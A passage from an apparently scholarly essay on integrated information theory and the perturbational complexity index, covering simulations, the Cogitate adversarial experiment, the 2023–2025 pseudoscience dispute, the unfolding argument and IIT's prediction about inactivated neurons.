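The last column leaves out networks that can be cut without loss and most simple one-way loops. Much of the agreement between the Lempel-Ziv score and Φ came from telling these easy cases apart from the rest. A low score was a fairly reliable sign of low Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in Φ. If this held for brains, a high score would be weak evidence of high Φ in unresponsive patients, whose high scores most need interpreting.

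The experiment tested plain Lempel-Ziv complexity rather than PCI itself. Nilsen and colleagues point out that plain Lempel-Ziv complexity can't distinguish a noisy system from an integrated one, while PCI's averaging and statistical test remove much of the noise. Their networks were also tiny and contained no randomness. Some shortcuts matched Φ almost perfectly, such as assuming that the weakest cut always isolates a single unit. But these still required the full table of transition probabilities and saved too little computing to be useful for much larger systems.

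Even measures built to capture integrated information disagree. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six of them on simulated networks of eight units and found that no two agreed consistently across all the analyses. Changing the same setting raised some measures and lowered others. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, counted 420 possible measures by combining five ways to divide a system, twelve pairs of probability distributions and seven ways to compare the distributions in each pair. Only a handful had the basic properties he wanted.

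A smaller simulation used a procedure closer to PCI. Jois and Nagaraj (2017), in *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information*, tested a measure proposed by Virmani and Nagaraj, which is calculated by disturbing a network and compressing its units' responses. Of the five eight-unit networks they tested, four scored 4.33, including a one-way chain and a two-way ring. Across those four, an early version of Φ ranged from 10.1 for the chain to 40.5 for the ring. Jois and Nagaraj think the compression measure gives the better answer because all four networks are connected and their units are equally variable. They ran each simulation only once, so the evidence is weak, but it illustrates how a compression measure can miss differences in wiring that affect Φ.

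### A simulated cortex

PCI and Φ differ most clearly when a digital computer simulates a brain. Massimini and his co-authors describe such a simulation in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*. Their model has 84 brain regions. Equations determine each region's average firing rate and voltage, and a map of the nerve fibres in a healthy person's brain determines how strongly the regions affect one another.

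The researchers simulated a pulse by adding a brief current to one region. They then compared the complexity of the next ten seconds of activity with that of the same run without a pulse. The pulse increased complexity as much as fivefold when the connections had an intermediate strength, but made little difference when they were much weaker or stronger. The measure is a ratio, so the 0.31 cutoff doesn't apply to it. Still, the model gave the sort of complex response that Massimini's group looks for in patients.

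According to IIT, this response does not show whether the computer is conscious, because consciousness depends on the causal structure of the physical machine, and the simulated brain is only a pattern in its memory. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through a case small enough to calculate. They designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate a system of four on-off units. The computer goes through the same states as the original system, with eight updates for each of the original's steps.

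The four original units form a single whole with a high Φ for its size. The computer simulating them has no integrated information as a whole and breaks up into 24 small groups, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers changed the simulated system, its causal structure changed a great deal, but the computer's stayed much the same. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Koch expect low Φ in computers partly because each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine.

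An index like PCI could not distinguish the original four-unit system from the computer simulating it. Four of the computer's memory registers hold the states of the four simulated units. Changing one register and recording all four once per simulated step would give the same matrix of ones and zeros as the original system, and therefore the same Lempel-Ziv count.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that, under IIT, a computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly even the neurons of a human brain, without having the human's experience. IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) notes that an artificial brain with a causal structure much like a natural one would count as conscious in the same sense as a person. Computational functionalists, who hold that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness whatever the hardware,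 would reject this distinction between simulating a brain and sharing its causal structure.

PCI can't settle this disagreement, because researchers calibrated it on people, and both sides agree about people. Anyone applying it to an AI system would also have to decide whether to disturb the simulated units or the transistors, and the two choices could give very different scores. A high score alone would therefore be weak evidence that a machine is conscious.

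### Weak IIT and the global workspace

In people, the PCI results support weak IIT, the claim that integration and differentiation help to explain consciousness. Weak IIT does not require a well-defined Φ. Barrett and colleagues think the results lend some support to the information and integration axioms but fit weak IIT as well as strong IIT. Several of the same researchers proposed this distinction in 2022, in *The strength of weak integrated information theory*.

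The results arguably fit global neuronal workspace theory too. On this theory, information becomes conscious when a brain-wide network broadcasts it to many specialised areas. The network relies on neurons with long fibres, which are especially dense in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Farisco and Jean-Pierre Changeux, one of the theory's founders, examine the match in *About the compatibility between the perturbational complexity index and the global neuronal workspace* (2023). Their main point is that both PCI and the workspace theory link consciousness to activity that travels far and lasts. A brain that can broadcast information should also give a complex response to a pulse, and damage to the broadcasting network should lower PCI.

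Farisco and Changeux also find differences between PCI and the workspace theory. The theory gives a special role to frontal and parietal networks and to feedback signals from higher to lower areas, while PCI doesn't single out any area or direction. PCI varies by degrees, but the theory describes conscious access as sudden and all-or-nothing. The theory also began as an account of how particular information becomes conscious, whereas PCI concerns whether someone is conscious at all. They think some of these conflicts may disappear, since the workspace network could make the brain's response complex.

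Differentiation is harder for the workspace theory to explain than integration. A theory based only on how far activity spreads would wrongly predict consciousness under xenon anaesthesia, because the pulse then sets off a widespread but uniform wave. Farisco and Changeux admit that workspace theorists have usually concentrated on integration, but point out that the original 1998 version included a "generator of diversity". A workspace theorist could also argue that a uniform wave carries no information to broadcast.

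Their further evidence is that propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine all reduce the variety of connection patterns in the brain. But people dream vividly on ketamine, so a drop in that kind of variety can't simply mean a loss of consciousness.

Other critics of IIT go further. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* suggests that PCI may suit workspace theories better than present-day IIT, because the idea behind PCI dates from before Tononi replaced functional integration with cause-effect structure. Farisco and Changeux are more cautious and say explicitly that a fit found after the fact is not evidence for the workspace theory.

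Supporters of IIT rely on the same point about timing. Marshall and colleagues argue that only IIT anticipated the need for both integration and differentiation before experiments established it, and that other theories explained it afterwards. Tononi and Massimini deserve real credit for making a prediction that could have failed, since a theory fitted to the results later might have been fitted just as easily to different ones.

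The credit for the prediction belongs to the ideas used to make it. To predict a simple response in deep sleep, Massimini and Tononi needed the concepts of integration and differentiation, which are both older than IIT, and the decision to test them by perturbation. They didn't need the exclusion axiom, the composition axiom or the claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, so someone who rejected all three could have predicted the same PCI values.

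## Whether the theory can be tested, and the dispute over its scientific standing

Massimini's sleep experiments could have produced evidence against the idea that consciousness needs integration and differentiation. It is less clear whether any experiment could produce evidence against the rest of integrated information theory, and researchers argued about this publicly, and sometimes bitterly, between 2023 and 2025. The dispute grew out of an experiment that didn't involve Massimini.

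### The Cogitate experiment

In June 2023, the Cogitate Consortium announced the results of a test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment in advance and neutral researchers carry it out. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the full results in Nature as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The authors include Tononi but not Massimini.

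The team showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. Participants watched for particular targets. Many of the key analyses used pictures irrelevant to this task, to separate seeing a picture from acting on it. The researchers scanned 120 of the participants with fMRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

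IIT's supporters expect the substrate of consciousness to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, and they registered three predictions.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Activity at the back of the cortex shows what a person is seeing, and adding prefrontal activity doesn't improve the reading | Held |
| How long does it last? | The activity lasts as long as the picture | Held for category, but not for the direction a face was pointing |
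| Which areas interact? | Visual areas stay synchronised while the picture is visible | Failed |

The second prediction passed under a lenient criterion, which required a lasting signal for only one feature. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked the picture's duration, as did only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes. The MEG data supported neither theory on this point. For the third prediction, the synchrony lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters expected. The team had just 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas and could have missed something, but Ferrante and colleagues still call this result the most direct challenge to IIT.

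Workspace theory had problems too. Its supporters predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

Other theories share IIT's first prediction and perhaps its second, so the success of those predictions gives little support to IIT in particular. The third is more distinctive, so its failure is more damaging. But the failure doesn't show that Φ itself is wrong, because several assumptions connect Φ to synchrony. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) explains that parts of an experience are supposed to be bound together when the underlying units share inputs and outputs, and that active areas that share inputs and outputs should fire in step. A supporter could drop the last assumption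 and keep the mathematics. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists on either side could respond in this way.

The Cogitate results have little direct bearing on PCI. Cogitate examined where and for how long the brain represents a particular thing a person sees, and its participants were awake throughout. PCI is meant to show whether someone is conscious at all.

### The 2023 letter

Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the Cogitate paper for Nature in July 2023 and doubted that it meaningfully tested the theories, according to The New York Times (2025). Lau then helped write an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. It went online on 15 September with 124 signatures.

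Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and former student of Tononi's, quoted the letter in full and attacked it in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. The signatories argued that Cogitate had tested only peripheral predictions, and that the pseudoscience label should apply until someone could test the theory as a whole. They objected that IIT attributes consciousness to an inactive grid of logic gates, and probably to very early human fetuses and to organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a dish. They also warned that public acceptance of the theory would affect the treatment of coma patients, the regulation of AI, stem cell research and abortion.

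In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Lau defined pseudoscience as something with little scientific support that "masquerades" as well established. IIT's supporters could answer this complaint about evidence and publicity by finding better evidence or making more modest claims, but neither would help a theory that nobody could ever test. Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, responded to the charge that IIT is untestable by saying that her team had tested it and "managed to falsify one of its predictions".

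Mudrik's reply is a good one for predictions about the brain, but it doesn't help with the logic gates, since no one can ask a grid of gates what it experiences. Hoel answered that a theory can have strange implications and still be scientific. Hoel also argued that rival theories seem to avoid such implications only because their supporters haven't made them precise enough to apply to any system.

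The ethical stakes are a reason to present IIT to the public carefully, but they don't affect whether the theory is testable. The risk to coma patients also looks smaller than the letter implies. The cutoff for PCI, the best-known clinical tool to come out of IIT, is based on people's reports of their own experience, so a hospital could use PCI without accepting anything IIT implies about logic gates.

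### The 2025 exchange

The critics made a more detailed case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in Nature Neuroscience in March 2025. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of a large group that included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are "untestable even in principle" (abstract).

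A theory with untestable core claims could still have led to two decades of successful experiments with magnetic stimulation, if the experiments tested something other than those claims. The 2023 letter, which Hoel quotes, had already discounted tests of "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. Someone who regards integration and differentiation as such components would say that PCI's success doesn't support IIT.

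Whether that is right depends on which version of IIT one means, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that strong IIT is true, a 30% chance that only weak IIT is true, and a 60% chance that both are false. Suppose also that the PCI results had a 90% chance of coming out as they did if either version is true, and a 30% chance otherwise. After the results, the three probabilities become about 17%, 50% and 33%. Strong IIT has become more likely, so it goes too far to say that PCI provides no support for it. But it is still a third as likely as weak IIT alone, as before. Because the results were equally likely under both versions, PCI gives no reason to prefer the strong theory to the weak one.

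Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*. The 22 authors include Massimini and Adenauer Casali, who were senior and first author on the 2013 paper that introduced PCI. According to their abstract, IIT accounts for consciousness in "objective, testable terms", and the attempts to label it pseudoscience expose a crisis in computational functionalism, which they regard as the dominant paradigm. The New York Times quoted them as writing that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new commentary "attempts damage control".

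The claim that computational functionalism is in crisis doesn't answer the critics' main charge, that IIT can't be tested, because that could be true or false whether or not functionalism is in trouble. The claim may explain why the two sides don't address each other's arguments, though, since functionalists naturally treat what a system does as the evidence for its consciousness, while IIT's supporters start from experience itself.

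Massimini's known part in the dispute is that he signed this reply, along with 21 other people. The reply defends the whole theory, which goes further than the essays he wrote alone. Its attack on functionalism and its remarks about fervour come from the whole group, so they should not be attributed to him personally.

Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) took a middle position in a third article, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. They critically assessed the charge of pseudoscience and looked for lessons the field could take from the dispute. Seth, who does not support IIT, had called the label inflammatory in 2023. He told Scientific American that year that IIT's core claims are harder to test than those of other theories because IIT is more ambitious, but that some of its predictions about neural activity are testable.

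### Parts that can fail separately

Renzo Comolatti, another author of the 2025 reply, had already given a fuller defence in a doctoral thesis that Massimini and Tononi supervised. In *When lightning strikes the brain*, Comolatti (2024) treats IIT as a research programme with mathematical, experimental and metaphysical sides. The chapter is an early version of an article planned with Massimini and two other co-authors.

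Comolatti argues that scientists rarely test a theory as a whole. They test single predictions, and a failed one may leave other parts of the programme intact. On this account, the PCI experiments were a "coarse-grained test" of integration and information. The thesis also describes several possible outcomes for IIT. The theory could be largely mistaken but still have given researchers useful measures and methods. Its successful predictions about the brain could become part of a different theory. Or it could be essentially correct, in which case a direct approximation of Φ would have to track levels of consciousness as accurately as PCI does now. Comolatti calls this last outcome "admittedly a remote possibility".

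This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing in IIT can be tested, but a weaker one to Klincewicz and colleagues, who directed their charge at the theory's core. If the parts of a theory can fail separately, they can also succeed separately, so the success of PCI gives little support to the claim that an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

Comolatti borrows the idea of a research programme from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who allowed scientists to protect a theory's core by revising the assumptions around it, provided the revisions led to new predictions that succeeded. IIT's supporters have not abandoned the prediction that failed. Gibbons and colleagues, who include Tononi and Koch, plan to test it again in macaques and mice, with probes that record individual neurons. Workspace theorists have been quicker to revise their predictions. The new protocol no longer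 treats a burst of activity at the end of a stimulus as a direct prediction of their theory, on the grounds that it should occur only if the subject notices the ending.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog published the best-known argument that IIT is untestable in principle. They direct it at every theory that ties consciousness to the brain's causal structure. According to *When philosophical nuance matters*, these theories include recurrent processing theory, which holds that consciousness depends on feedback between brain areas.

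The argument relies on the fact that a network without feedback can do the same job as one with feedback. For example, a device could watch a light at four successive moments and report whether it flashed an odd number of times. One design uses a single unit that feeds back on itself, switching state only when the light flashes. Another uses four units in a row, each of which combines the previous unit's output with what the light does next. The two designs give the same answer for all 16 possible sequences of flashes. The second is an "unfolded" version of the first, with extra units in place of the loop, so signals only move forward.

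According to IIT, the unfolded device has no consciousness, because a strictly one-way system has a Φ of zero. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the 2014 paper that introduced the third version of the theory, applies this even to very complicated systems.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Researchers find out whether someone is conscious from what the person says or does.
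2. For any network with feedback, a large enough network without feedback can produce the same behaviour.
3. The first network may have high Φ, but the second has none.
4. So two systems could give identical reports in every experiment, and IIT would count only one of them as conscious.

If both sets of reports are good evidence, IIT is false. If the unfolded system's reports don't count, IIT's supporters need some other way to check that the system is unconscious, and it isn't clear what that could be. They reject the assumption that systems with the same behaviour must have the same experience. They don't dispute the second or third step, since the 2014 paper describes one-way "zombie" systems.

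Unfolding a human brain is not feasible in practice. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* puts the resources needed at more than astronomical, even for a few hundred milliseconds of activity. The paper also says that an unfolded network tends to behave differently from the original once it is disturbed. This matters more for Massimini's work, because his method disturbs the brain with a magnetic pulse. The disturbance can travel back and forth in a network with feedback, but only towards the output in an unfolded one.

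PCI therefore seems to have an advantage over ordinary behavioural tests, because it probes the inside of the system, but researchers would still have to decide whether an internal difference mattered for consciousness. Suppose they could stimulate a person and an unfolded copy of that person's brain, and the person scored 0.5 and the copy 0.2. (The copy might well score higher, since one-way networks can also give complex responses.) Both would insist that they were awake and could see the room. Researchers trust PCI because its results matched people's reports, and here it would contradict the copy's report. By the standard used to calibrate the index, PCI would be wrong about the copy.

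So PCI doesn't defeat the unfolding argument, though an instrument for human patients doesn't need to.

In 2021, Johannes Kleiner and Hoel extended the problem beyond IIT in what they call the substitution argument. Any test of a theory of consciousness compares the theory's prediction, which may come from a brain scan, with an inference about the subject's experience, usually drawn from a report. If one can change the system in a way that alters the prediction but not the report, the prediction and the inference will conflict. According to Hoel, this applies to every contemporary theory of consciousness he and Kleiner know of. One possible response is to test theories only on systems already known to be conscious, such as human brains. Massimini calibrates PCI in a similar way, but this restriction rules out directly testing what IIT implies about logic gates and computers.

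### Inactive and inactivated neurons

A claim similar to the one about logic gates applies to the human brain. In IIT, consciousness depends on what the units of a system can do to one another, and a silent unit can still make a difference. The theory therefore distinguishes inactive neurons, which could fire but happen not to, from inactivated neurons, which something such as a drug prevents from firing. Comolatti notes that on this view inactive neurons may contribute directly to an experience, while inactivated ones do not.

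Suppose that neuron A inhibits neuron B. B has a 20% chance of firing next if A is silent and a 5% chance if A fires, which averages 12.5%. A's silence therefore raises B's chance of firing above the average, and IIT's measure of this effect is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.125), or about 0.14. Now suppose that a drug stops A from firing. B's chance is still 20%, but because A can no longer fire, the average is also 20% and the measure is 0.2 × log₂(1), which is zero. B behaves the same way in both cases, but according to IIT the cause-effect structure has changed, and the experience may have changed with it.

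This is a much more distinctive prediction than a drop in PCI during sleep. If consciousness depends on neural activity alone, disabling a neuron that was already silent should make no difference. IIT's supporters also openly endorse the principle behind this prediction. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, includes a table written by the proponents of five theories, which gives IIT's key neural feature as a lattice of units in a state of causal "readiness", "regardless of activity".

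The prediction doesn't seem to have been tested directly yet. Comolatti lists it among those that could turn out to be wrong, and Cogitate didn't address it. In the planned animal experiments, Gibbons and colleagues will use light to inactivate prefrontal neurons in mice, to find out whether the back of the cortex still represents a stimulus when those neurons are silenced. They don't plan to compare inactivated neurons with neurons that are merely quiet.

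A proper test would be technically difficult, because an experimenter would have to disable neurons that were already silent without disturbing any others. A deeper obstacle is that no report could confirm the prediction in its strict form, although it is the one that most clearly separates IIT from its rivals. Speaking, pressing a button and storing a memory all depend on neural activity. If activity throughout the brain is the same whether the silent neurons are intact or disabled, the person will give the same report, even if the experience was different. If the report does change, activity must have changed somewhere, and a rival theorist can point to that as the explanation.
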